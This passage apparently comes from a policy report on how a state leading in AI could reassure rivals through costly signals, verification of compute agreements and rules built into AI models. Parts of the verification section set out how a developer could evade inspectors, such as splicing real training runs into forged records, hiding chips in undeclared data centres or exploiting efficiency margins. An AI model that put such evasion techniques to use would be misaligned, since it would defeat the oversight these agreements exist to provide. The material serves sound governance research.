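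| The leader accepts a penalty of 60 for dominating and the rival waits | 0 | 0, by keeping its promise |

A restrained leader would sacrifice up to 20 to avoid a war, because it would lose 20 in the war. An aggressive leader would sacrifice up to 70, because peace saves it the same 20 and lets it gain 50 from domination. It can therefore match any sacrifice a restrained leader would make, so the rival learns nothing from a sacrifice of 15. A sacrifice of 30 should alarm the rival, because only a leader that expected to profit from domination would give up so much for peace.

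Installment costs fail for the same reason. A leader that has to pay for inspectors every year pays whether or not it dominates its rival, so the expense gives it no reason to hold back. Neither signal changes the rival's original guess about the leader. A rival that would lose 100 if dominated still waits only when it puts the chance of aggression at 20% or less.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty is 60, an aggressive leader would end up 10 worse off by dominating than by leaving the rival alone, so it keeps its promise. Any penalty of at least 50 has this effect. A restrained leader readily accepts the penalty because it never expects to incur it. The rival still cannot tell which kind of leader it faces, but it no longer needs to, because both kinds behave alike. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. A deposit of the same size, which the leader forfeits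 by dominating, also restrains both kinds, though the leader loses the deposit if war breaks out too.

A penalty for breaking the promise can reveal which leader is aggressive only if it deters that leader from promising at all. The penalty must be at least 70, so that promising and then dominating leaves the aggressive leader no better off than a war. Even then, the leader could make the promise and keep it, which is better for it than a war if it loses nothing by restraint. So it will refuse to promise only if it also expects to lose at least 20 by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it is convinced that the rival would then build its own powerful AI and become a threat. Such a leader would rather fight now than promise, and the rival attacks because the refusal shows that the leader is aggressive.

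The rival has then learned what it wanted to know, but the two countries are at war. For avoiding a preventive war, the pooling outcome is clearly better, even though the rival never learns which kind of government it faced. A dominant leader's rivals may get more protection from a promise that would bind an aggressive government than from proof that the current government is kind, although much of the discussion of signals treats them as a way of revealing character.

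The fear of leaving an advantage unused also makes a penalty less effective. Suppose an aggressive leader expects to lose 15 if it shows restraint. It will dominate its rival despite a penalty of 60, because a net loss of 10 is better than a loss of 15, and only a penalty of 65 or more will stop it. Americans who believe that China would use any respite to catch up are therefore harder to deter with a penalty than the simple version of the game implies.

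### What the game leaves out

In the game, a leader that breaks its promise always incurs the penalty. If an aggressive leader saw only an even chance of incurring it, a penalty of 100 would deter that leader only as much as a certain penalty of 50. In practice, as Patell and Guest acknowledge, a leader with a decisive advantage might expect to face very little penalty, since it might have outgrown the countries that could once have imposed one. No one knows how much a government capable of domination would value it, either. A penalty that would restrain today's officials would fail if their successors valued domination at 80, which is the type-shift problem.

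The conclusion about sunk costs is more robust, but it also depends on assumptions. Patell and Guest assume that war is equally bad for both kinds of leader. If war would instead mean a loss of 80 for a restrained leader and 20 for an aggressive one, the restrained leader would sacrifice up to 80 and the aggressive one only up to 70, so a sacrifice of 75 would tell them apart. Restrained leaders quite plausibly do dread war more, but the difference would have to exceed the whole value of domination. That is unlikely if domination is valuable enough to have frightened the rival in the first place.

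The same sacrifice could also hurt an aggressive leader more than a restrained one. A restrained government might lose 10 points of value by closing a military unit that prepares cyberattacks, while a government that planned to use the unit might lose 75. Arms reductions have traditionally reassured people in roughly this way. But a leader who expects their AI to provide far better weapons within a few years gives up little by scrapping current ones, whatever their plans.

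Sunk costs still fail to show restraint when the technology may not give the leader a decisive advantage. If the chance of that advantage is only one in five, the prospect of domination is worth 10 to an aggressive leader instead of 50. An aggressive leader would then sink up to 30 for peace, which is still more than the 20 a restrained leader would sink. Doubts about the technology help only by making the rival less inclined to attack.

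### A more hopeful model of trust

The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in work published in 2000 and 2005, was much more optimistic about what gestures can do. In the usual model, as Yoder explains it, each state is unsure of the other's preferences. A trustworthy state would rather cooperate with a cooperating partner than exploit it, and an untrustworthy state has the opposite preference. Cooperating is risky because the worst outcome for either type is to be the only one that cooperates. Kydd's example is a trade treaty followed by a security treaty. If both states keep the trade treaty, each becomes confident enough to cooperate on security, which matters more.

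An untrustworthy state might also keep the trade treaty so that it can cheat on security later. Whether it does depends on what it gives up by waiting. Suppose that cheating on trade would bring it 10 and end all further cooperation. If cheating later on security would bring it 5, it cheats on trade and reveals that it is untrustworthy. If cheating on security would bring it 50, it keeps the trade treaty, and other states can't tell it from a trustworthy one. An early gesture can separate the two kinds of state when it requires an untrustworthy one to pass up something it wants more than what it would gain by cheating later.

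In Patell and Guest's game, an aggressive leader gains nothing by misbehaving early and stands to gain domination later. These payoffs, more than any disagreement about psychology, explain why their conclusion is much more pessimistic than Kydd's.

Yoder thinks shifts in power generally create this difficulty. A rising state that wants to overturn the international order has good reason to behave well while others can still stop it. In the early 2000s China cooperated with American-led institutions, but some American observers noted that a hostile China would have done the same, because cooperation kept the United States from containing it while its economy grew. The United States remained uncertain about China's intentions and hedged. China now faces the same uncertainty about the United States.

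Even honest states may hesitate to make a convincing gesture of restraint. A state can show it will fight by buying weapons, which it can use if it has to, but to show it won't attack, it usually has to make itself weaker against everyone. If the United States gave up AI for cyberattacks to reassure China, Russia would benefit as well. Honest states therefore tend to offer small gestures, which dishonest ones can copy with little sacrifice.

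Yoder suggests that reassurance is still possible and that the worried state can help in two ways. It can impose limited containment whatever the rising state does, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly. Or it can withdraw from a region and see how the rising state behaves once it is free to act there. Like Kydd's trade treaty, withdrawal offers a temptation while the stakes are still small. If the rising state were a leader in AI, withdrawal would reveal an impatient aggressor, but it would be unlikely to reveal a patient one that expected to control the region in a few years anyway.

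### Who would punish a broken promise

The penalty for breaking most real promises is what political scientists call audience costs, the political damage a government suffers at home or abroad when it goes back on its public word. Audience costs are a major reason threats are believable. A leader who publicly threatens war and then backs down looks weak or incompetent to voters, so a public threat is dangerous only for a leader who is bluffing.

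Voters are less likely to punish a broken assurance than a broken threat. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would turn on a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain. Yoder notes that voters generally care more about their country's reputation for toughness than about its concessions, and that experiments have found weaker audience costs for assurances than for threats, or none at all. Kydd proposed that leaders could bind themselves by publicly embracing a pacifist ideology, but a government that did this to reassure one country would find it harder to defend itself against others.

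Sunk costs may still be of some use here. Patell and Guest suggest that voters might resent the waste if a government spent heavily on showing restraint and then abandoned it. The spending would not be evidence of the government's character, but it would make changing course more politically damaging. This is a guess, and it requires voters to resent the waste more than they welcome the gains from abandoning restraint.

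Allies could also punish the leader for breaking its word, but only if they disapproved, the leader needed them, and they had alternatives to what it provides. The United States' most important allies in Asia fear China themselves, so they might not disapprove. European governments might well disapprove, but they will need years to build alternatives to American AI. Rivals can normally hold a state to its word because it expects to deal with them again, but a country with a decisive advantage might not care how others dealt with it.

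Patell and Guest think that a United States that grew rich through AI and left its rivals in peace would be better off in some respects than one that ruled them as a tyrant. It would therefore still lose something by breaking a promise to leave them in peace, but they don't expect this to be enough to make the promise credible by itself.

### How people judge assurances in experiments

Theorists assume that governments interpret signals as players in a game would. Most of the experimental evidence comes from studies of ordinary Americans rather than government officials. These studies can at least show whether a record of restraint influences anyone.

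Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested this in March 2018 with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans (*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, 2021). Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkaku Islands. China promises peaceful relations if the United States agrees and threatens to act if it refuses. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over another group of islands or pressed Vietnam for more.

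Respondents then said whether they thought China would challenge American forces in the region even if the United States gave in. On a scale from 0 to 4, average confidence in China's assurance was 1.72 when China had pressed Vietnam for more and 2.06 when it had kept the deal. Chinese military superiority lowered confidence by 0.18 and raised belief in China's threat by 0.40. China's record with Vietnam had no measurable effect on belief in the threat. Respondents were about 13% less willing to resist the demand when China had kept its deal with Vietnam.

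So a state can apparently become more reassuring without becoming less frightening, which helps powerful states, but the effect is small. If we read the scale as running evenly from 0% to 100%, a clean record changed the estimated chance of further Chinese pressure by about eight or nine percentage points. A rival that puts the chance of aggression at 60% and can tolerate at most 40% needs a drop of 20 points. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that keeping one agreement would not be enough to reassure a rival that was seriously considering an attack.

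Another limitation is that China's bad record in the scenario included bullying Vietnam as well as going back on a deal, so respondents may have been reacting to the bullying. Patell and Guest cite a later survey experiment that separated the two, and they take it as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Some also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. For China, this information lowered belief in its future commitments by 0.40 on a four-point scale, and the share of respondents likely to believe them fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, belief fell by only 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91.

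A broken promise therefore does damage a country's reputation for keeping its word, even when its behaviour is otherwise the same. Yet respondents were not measurably less willing to work with either government afterwards, and they were far more forgiving towards the ally than towards the rival. This weakens the case for relying on audience costs to restrain the United States. Its allies could hurt it most by withdrawing their cooperation, but if they resemble these respondents, they are also the most likely to excuse a breach. The experiment also measured only what happened after a breach, and did not test whether people trust a promise more when breaking it would harm the country that made it.

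In both experiments, Americans judged other countries. Chinese officials judging the United States would have a different record in mind. Cebul and colleagues recall that Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme after the United States assured him in 2003 that it would not press for regime change, but it intervened against him in 2011. They also cite the more encouraging precedent of Otto von Bismarck, who took no Austrian territory after defeating Austria and France, and bound Germany by a series of treaties. This helped to delay an alliance between France and Russia for decades, though his successors undermined the policy. Germany was then the strongest power on the continent, but its neighbours could still combine against it, and eventually did.

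People also tend to accept information that fits what they already believe and dismiss what does not, as Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) found in *The Price of Peace*. If they are right, how costly a signal seems depends a good deal on who is looking at it, though theorists usually treat cost as a property of the signal itself. A hawk in Beijing who is sure that Washington wants domination could dismiss an American concession as a trick, while a dove could see the same concession as a real change.

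People seem biased towards suspicion. *Quick on the Draw*, an experiment on how Americans interpret other states' military moves, found that they saw mobilising a small part of an army as aggressive but did not see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory. If Chinese officials react similarly, a single US military exercise could undo the benefit of several costly signals of restraint.

Some evidence suggests that politicians pay attention to costly signals. For *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) surveyed members of Israel's parliament and the public. Both groups took tied hands and sunk costs as evidence of resolve, meaning willingness to fight. This makes it harder to dismiss experiments on the public as irrelevant to governments. But it is weak evidence about signals of restraint, because people may be much slower to believe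 that an enemy won't fight than that it will.

Quek's own experiments gave mixed results. In three of them, reported in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, determined players were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but observers did not back down as the senders had expected. In his later tests of all four kinds of cost, each could improve credibility when the cost was high, and reducible costs could do so even when it was low. The success of expensive sunk costs is hard to reconcile with Patell and Guest's game, in which sunk costs reveal nothing. Perhaps people take a large sacrifice as a sign of sincerity without working out what an impostor would have been willing to pay, though an intelligence agency that feared for its country's survival probably would work it out.

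None of these experiments put people in the position of a government facing a country that could soon overpower it for good. The closest finding is that regional superiority alone made China's assurances less credible. Total superiority would presumably reduce their credibility far more.

### Which signals suit a leader in AI

The policy statements and United Nations votes that CSET lists under "tying hands" are the right kind of signal by the game's standard, because a government would suffer a penalty only if it went back on them. But the penalty is far too small, since the embarrassment of contradicting a vote would hardly deter a government that thought domination worth having. Companies can make public pledges of the same kind, and they have broken some of them.

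Larger penalties work only if someone can impose them. While the United States still depends on foreign chip factories, customers and military bases, other countries can credibly threaten to punish it for breaking its promises. A treaty committing several of them to cut off supplies after a breach would bind an American government much more tightly now than after it had learned to do without those supplies. A rival could rely on such a promise while the United States approached dominance, which is when the rival is most tempted to attack. It could not rely on the promise afterwards unless the penalty were already beyond the leader's control or the forbidden act had become impossible.

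A $10 billion testing laboratory would be a poor signal of peaceful intentions, since an aggressive government also wants its AI to work properly. It might still reassure a rival whose main fear is an accident, but that reassurance would come almost entirely from the laboratory's test results rather than its expense.

The installment cost of paying for foreign inspectors does not show restraint, because an aggressive leader would pay it too. But every year, a leader with something to hide would risk the inspectors finding an undeclared data centre or a model trained to attack power grids. How much this would reassure Beijing depends on what the inspectors could see.

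## How rivals could verify an AI developer's claims

Verification means checking whether a claim is true without relying on the claimant's word. For example, foreign inspectors at an American data centre could count its chips, read its electricity meters and question its staff. Here, "developer" means a government together with the AI companies on its territory, because an American company could hardly let Chinese inspectors into its data centres without the US government's permission.

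Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways of checking how a country uses its AI chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, ask what kinds of AI agreements countries could verify today and what kinds they could verify after five years of serious effort. Both groups are cautiously optimistic but list many unsolved problems. Brundage contributed to both studies, so their similar conclusions are weaker evidence than they would be from two separate teams.

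### Declared and undeclared computing

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train an AI model above a certain size. Each government would declare its large data centres and what it uses them for, and the other would have to check that the declarations are true and leave nothing out. Baker and colleagues divide this into four claims:

1. The developer really did the work it declared.
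2. That work complies with the agreement.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. The country has no large undeclared data centre, and no equivalent collection of chips scattered over smaller sites.

A developer that cheats only has to get one false claim past the inspectors, and will choose the one they are least likely to catch. If inspectors had a 90% chance of spotting a false training record but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, they would have about a 20% chance of catching a competent cheat. Better ways of checking training records would hardly improve that chance.

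Proving that no hidden data centre exists is harder than proving a claim about a declared one, where inspectors have an address and a specific account to test. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can easily prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparable way to prove it lacks one. Inspectors might search a hundred suspicious warehouses and find nothing, yet the data centre could still be in another. Satellite images help, but a government could build underground, under water or inside what looks like a factory. Hiding a data centre in these ways requires extra contractors, who might reveal it.

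The best way to detect a hidden AI project is to count chips, because AI needs specialised chips that exist in limited numbers. If records from the chip factories show that a country received a million chips, and inspectors find 970,000 of them in declared data centres, at most 30,000 can be in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues call a project large-scale if it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, so the country could still be running a forbidden project with the missing 3%.

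To account for chips, inspectors would track them from the factory until they are destroyed and regularly ask to see a random sample. Chips that a country bought before the agreement are harder to account for, because nobody was tracking them. The count would also miss chips from a secret factory, though Harack and colleagues note that the money and engineers a country devotes to known factories cannot be used for secret ones. If developers learn to train large models across many small sites, as Harack and colleagues assume they will, satellites will become less useful, but the chip records will still work.

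### Checking one data centre

Suppose the agreement forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses a limit on computation as its example, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to base a rule on how dangerous a model is. The figures below are illustrative.

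The inspectors visit a declared data centre with 10,000 chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Electricity meters on the servers show that all the chips were running the whole time, and the inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. The operator declares that it carried out 10²⁵ operations that month, all for permitted models.

The inspectors now have to work out whether that much work would have kept the chips busy. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. According to Baker and colleagues, they may achieve anything from less than 1% to around 90% of their theoretical peak, and about 50% is common in training. One of their methods uses this formula:

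chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × share of peak achieved)

At 50% of peak, the declared work accounts for 5.6 million chip-hours. That leaves 1.6 million, or 23% of the total, for something else. A secret project using all of this spare time would need almost three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the inspectors might not worry. But if the country could combine the spare time of ten such data centres, the project would take less than four months.

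The gap may also have an innocent explanation. If the operator's engineers achieved only 40% of peak, the declared work took 6.9 million chip-hours and less than 4% is missing. Inspectors would therefore find it hard to tell an honest operator with mediocre engineers from a cheating one with good engineers. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume high efficiency, so that nobody can hide a secret project by claiming to be inefficient, and that honest operators get technical help to reach that efficiency. They acknowledge that this help means transferring technology to a rival, which may be hard to justify to US policymakers.

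Inspectors can also compare the power meter readings with the pattern they would expect from the declared work, because different kinds of work draw power in different patterns. This comparison is imperfect, since power use also depends on the type of calculation and the cooling. Meta found that the speed of training its Llama 3 model varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

The inspectors could also install network taps, devices that record a random sample of the data passing between servers. Traffic that does not fit the declared work would be a reason to look more closely. But manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced and secret hardware before taps could capture everything that passes between individual chips. Taps placed further from the chips are easier to install but capture less of the traffic.

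### Re-running samples of the work

All of this assumes that the operator did the work it declared. It might have invented a harmless training run to explain what its chips were doing. To test this, the inspectors can ask for the snapshots that developers save as a model trains. They choose two consecutive snapshots at random, start from the earlier one, and run the declared code on the declared data. If the declaration is true, the result should be very close to the later snapshot.

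A forger can still defeat a simple version of this test by joining pieces of several real training runs and presenting them as one. Every piece passes when the inspectors re-run it, and only the joins are false, so a random sample will probably miss them. Baker and colleagues recommend checking every segment with tests that need little computing power, such as looking for sudden jumps in the numbers that make up the model. A forger can also write code that looks like training but only copies a finished model out of the data file.

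Baker and colleagues consider the defences from Choi and colleagues' 2023 work the most powerful. The developer must start training from random numbers and use its data in a random order, and inspectors must be able to confirm that both were random. Inspectors also check whether each snapshot has "memorised" the most recent training data, as a model in training normally does. Researchers have tested these defences only on a limited scale. A random order is impossible when a model generates its own data during training, which is common in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the data, but this gives a forger more opportunities to cheat.

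### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large AI projects involve many people, and a developer that cheats has to keep them quiet. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on the first Gemini lists 1,254. These lists probably leave out many of the people who build data centres and supply their equipment. Inspectors could interview some of the people involved in a project, within limits agreed beforehand, and look for contradictions between their answers and the developer's declarations.

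Some employees might report a violation if they had a safe way to do so. An encrypted messaging app would do little to protect someone whose government has put a camera in the office and spyware on the computer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer regularly send all relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. While there, employees could also read the declarations about their own work and say whether they were true.

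The inspectors could also offer whistleblowers money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information helps it collect, and paid about $600 million in 2023. Rewards tempt people to make false allegations, so Baker and colleagues propose paying only for allegations the inspectors have confirmed independently. They also suggest offering whistleblowers asylum.

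Asylum is probably the more important offer. Someone who reports a bank to an American regulator may lose a career, but an engineer who reveals a secret military project to a foreign power could go to prison for life, and might consider it treason anyway. So the success of financial whistleblowing is weak evidence of how many people would come forward.

A violation is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If 300 people knew and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 95%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. In practice the chances are not independent, because fear and patriotism affect everyone in a project at once. A government can also choose a small group of loyal people and watch them closely, and it will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the work of building AI.

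Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national agencies. But an agency may be unable to show other governments its evidence without exposing its sources. Harack and colleagues doubt that people are reliable enough to verify an agreement by themselves and would use them mainly alongside technical checks. Their caution seems right for a rule that a government badly wants to break. Still, human sources might discover tampering with a meter that the meter itself would not show.

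### The conflict between proof and secrecy

An inspector with full access to a data centre can steal the information in it. The numbers that make up a trained model, called its weights, are especially valuable because a thief could use them to run the model without training it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a method suitable for road traffic data may be unacceptable for state secrets or the recipe for Coca-Cola.

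The conflict between inspection and secrecy has damaged earlier agreements. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security services would help foreign powers attack his regime. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have seen the trade secrets of ordinary biotechnology firms. A government that refuses to admit inspectors may therefore be cheating, or it may be protecting other secrets.

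Several methods could let inspectors test secret material without reading it. One is a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string, but even a slightly different file would give a different string. The developer gives inspectors the string when it does the work. If it later presents the file for testing, they can recalculate the string to confirm that the developer has not substituted a more innocuous file.

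The testing could happen in a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard. The developer supplies its encrypted files and the inspectors supply their tests, which also stay secret so that the developer cannot prepare for them. Only the results leave the data centre. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which the inspectors supply the computers and the host controls the building. The host searches people as they leave, checks every cable and, if necessary, shields the room against radio signals.

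Confidential computing, a feature already built into some of the leading AI chips, is meant to do something similar inside the chip. It lets two parties combine secret data in a program they have both approved, and is meant to reveal only the result. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. The pilot is encouraging, but it did not test the technology against a participant trying to cheat with the resources of a state.

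Harack and colleagues base one of their two main proposals on this feature, but Baker and colleagues trust it much less. According to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. The inspectors would also have to trust chips whose manufacturer might be helping the other side. Baker and colleagues have the better argument for an agreement between the United States and China, and Harack and colleagues call for more research on whether the technology can withstand very sophisticated attacks.

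The host also has to worry about the inspectors' equipment, since a power meter could contain a transmitter or a device for sabotage. Both countries could use the same simple, public design and take apart a random sample of the devices. That would work for a meter but is much harder for an advanced chip, because nobody can examine a chip's whole structure without destroying it.

If the neutral data centre reports only "pass" or "fail", it leaks almost nothing, but inspectors cannot ask follow-up questions about a strange result. Each extra answer makes the test more convincing but reveals a little more. Military secrecy makes this worse, because armed forces will not want to tell a rival where their chips are, and the rival needs to know the locations to be sure it has counted them all.

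### Readiness, cost and a Cold War rehearsal

The table summarises how Baker and colleagues assess the six methods. They based their study partly on interviews with 18 experts and published it as a working paper before formal peer review.

| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data that a chip used | Skilled attackers can probably defeat today's versions | Secure versions may require new chips |
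| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research and manufacturing |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running of samples | Computing that the declared work does not explain | Small projects fit within the margin of error | Needs research and installation |
| Whistleblower programmes | Almost any violation that employees know of | A small, loyal group may keep quiet | Could start soon |
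| Interviews | Contradictions in the official account | People may lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Almost any violation, including hidden sites | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Already in use |

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Separate devices such as network taps might take only several months to design, build and install. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock. They think serious work would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale verification. These timelines are informed guesses, since nobody has built such a system.

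Neither group estimates the cost of the whole system. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million insecure chips would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. Attaching a sensor to every chip would mean making and installing millions of sensors, though one per server rack would be enough if inspectors accepted a larger margin of error. Storing records of how people use a large model would add around 0.01% to the cost of running it.

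Verification research has cost very little by comparison. In 2024, donors gave $4.1 million for one family of verification devices, enough to buy fewer than 140 of those $30,000 chips. In 2025, they announced a further $2 million to $10 million for related hardware. Interest has since grown. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

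In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but years later they were still arguing about how to measure the explosions, and the treaty remained unratified. In 1988 they tried out measurement methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists helped measure an American test in Nevada, and American scientists helped measure a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. They compared seismometer readings with those from a cable buried near the bomb. The speed at which the shock wave crushed the cable indicated the size of the explosion. In 1990 the two governments signed detailed rules for such measurements, and the treaty came into force.

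The experiment showed that rivals could take useful measurements with their own instruments at each other's secret sites. But both sides had announced their explosions, so it did not test whether either could detect a concealed one. In an AI version, each country could run an agreed training job in one of its data centres, along with a secret one for the other side to find. If the visitors missed it, both governments would learn that before relying on the method for their security.

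### Domestic oversight comes first

In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon use a game to examine when two rival states could hold back from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. In the first stage of the game, each state decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry, beyond what its domestic policy requires. In the second, they interact repeatedly until AGI arrives. In every period, each state can comply with an agreement to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret, and neither can directly see whether the other is complying.

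A government must first supervise its own AI companies, because it cannot prove anything about them if it does not know what they are doing. Without a list of large American data centres, for example, the US government could not provide one to China, and it might wrongly declare in good faith that no American company was training a forbidden model. Sytsma and Moon recommend registers of computing hardware, licences, audits of facilities and compulsory incident reports, which would create records for foreign inspectors to check.

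Oversight costs money and exposes secrets, so a state may see little point in it if it expects its rival to remain opaque. The rival may reason the same way, and restraint can then fail even though both would prefer it. Whether an agreement is possible depends on the state that finds transparency more burdensome, so Sytsma and Moon suggest that a state consider helping its rival build up its own oversight, with technical assistance or shared monitoring equipment.

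Government oversight can also make rivals less confident in a developer's claims. A government that supervises its companies closely can keep better records, but it can also forge them more easily and intimidate whistleblowers. Rivals already tend to see a company's AI as its government's, and a national register of chips may strengthen that impression. A US register would probably reassure Beijing only if Chinese inspectors could examine it.

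### Why verification weakens as AGI approaches

Inspectors need time to catch a cheat, and other states need time to punish it. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance each month of detecting a secret project. The chance that they detect it before AGI arrives is 84% (1 − 0.95³⁶) if AGI is 36 months away, but 26% (1 − 0.95⁶) if it is six months away.

The punishment shrinks even faster. Suppose the other states cut off trade with the cheat from the month after they catch it until AGI arrives. A state that starts cheating 36 months before AGI would lose about 19 months of trade on average, allowing for the chance that nobody catches it. One that starts six months before would lose less than one month on average. Better detection could raise that second loss to six months at most, even if the state were certain to be caught immediately.

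Even without inspectors, a state may be less likely to cheat if it expects a rushed AGI to endanger everyone, including itself. This fear does not deter a state that thinks AGI is controllable and wants to build it first. Sytsma and Moon conclude that when AGI is close, only arrangements that tie a state's position after AGI to its conduct beforehand may still deter it. They want states to develop these arrangements early, while ordinary punishment still works. The arrangements would also have to hold after power shifts, since a state with a decisive advantage may be able to ignore its earlier agreements.

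This result is a problem given the estimates of readiness. If the technical methods need several years of work and governments begin only when AGI looks close, inspectors will get their tools just as the tools lose much of their power to deter. A government that thinks AGI is decades away has the least reason to pay for a verification system, even though it has the most time to build one.

### What inspectors could not tell a rival

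Passing an inspection shows only that a developer followed a particular rule, and that rule may be a poor proxy for what the rival cares about. Developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing, so in a few years a model built within today's computing limit may be dangerous. Baker and colleagues think states probably cannot use verification to prevent a given capability indefinitely. They suggest using it to monitor the most advanced systems, which would give states time to prepare defences before others acquire the same abilities.

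Inspectors would also struggle to determine how a developer uses a model after training it. Most of the methods are designed to detect thousands of chips running for months, and a hacking unit might need far fewer. Harack and colleagues think robust agreements on building cyberweapons are infeasible because states can develop and stockpile the weapons in secret. They expect that even after five years of effort, states could verify only limited rules on AI-enabled weapons. So inspectors might be able to assure Chen, the Chinese security minister, that the next American model was no larger than the US government had declared, but they could not assure him that nobody was using Mythos to prepare an attack on Chinese power grids.

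Above all, inspectors cannot tell what a government will want to do later. They can only warn others when its behaviour changes, which is what Brundage asked for in his definition of a benign developer. How early that warning comes depends on how much computing power the government already has. If the data centre in the earlier example stopped all its permitted work and expelled the inspectors, it could exceed the limit of 10²⁶ operations in less than eight months. Ten such data centres together could do it in just over three weeks. Nuclear inspectors call this interval the breakout time, and the shorter it is, the more often they have to visit.

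Countries could lengthen the breakout time by limiting how many chips each country owns. This would be a much greater sacrifice than a limit on training, because chips also run hospital software and scientific simulations. A limit on chips would be simpler to check in one respect, since inspectors would no longer have to know what the chips were doing. But they would have to be confident they had found all the chips.

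## Building the limits into AI systems and weapons

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes it impossible for a government to do what others fear. If a government had taken such a step, nobody would need to predict what it would want to do later. A dominant government might decide that it could bear the penalty for attacking a rival, but a foreclosure guarantee would remove its ability to attack. Here "developer" means the AI company that trains the models, and "leader" means the state that might use them.

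An AI system could provide such a guarantee by lacking the feared capability, such as the ability to help disable another country's nuclear forces. Or it could have the capability but refuse to use it, even when its owner asked. Dangerous abilities tend to appear as by-products of general ability, so a developer would have to remove or suppress them deliberately. A system that refuses still has the ability, so the rival has to trust that it will keep refusing the people who control it.

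An imperfect guarantee can still help. In the earlier example, a rival that was sure the leader would gain a decisive advantage would hold off only if the chance of domination fell from 60% to 20%. The rival would be just reassured enough if it believed that built-in limits would stop two out of three attempts at domination.

### Rules in a model specification

A model specification is a published document that describes how a developer intends its AI system to behave. The developer trains the system to follow it. Patell and Guest suggest that American specifications could include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. If this assurance to rival states worked, a model would refuse to help an American general plan the subjugation of China.

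Patell and Guest think such a rule would have some value as a signal even if Americans could easily get round it. The government could strengthen it by adopting a public procedure for changing specifications, auditing any removal of the rule, and letting very few people use models without it. An official who wanted to misuse a model would then have to break more rules and involve more people. These are small obstacles for a government set on domination, but they might give others some warning.

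Developers have already written rules about power into their specifications, mostly to address a different danger. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic instructs its model Claude never to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. Anthropic argues that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by replacing them. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using its models for mass surveillance, for creating cyberweapons or for eroding participation in civic life.

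These rules address the public's fear of a coup or a tyrannical company. They would reassure Beijing less, because an elected president who ordered an attack on China through the proper channels would not be seizing power illegitimately. A rule against cyberweapons is closer to what China's security minister wants, if it applies to the models that American agencies use. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models, but has said that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

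The developer can also rewrite the document. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared a revised version with the previous one. OpenAI left its red lines unchanged and kept the rule that "root" instructions, which neither users nor business customers can override, come only from the Model Spec. But it moved a principle about controlling and reporting side effects from the root level to one that users can override. The change may make little practical difference, but OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to make it and could move other rules the same way.

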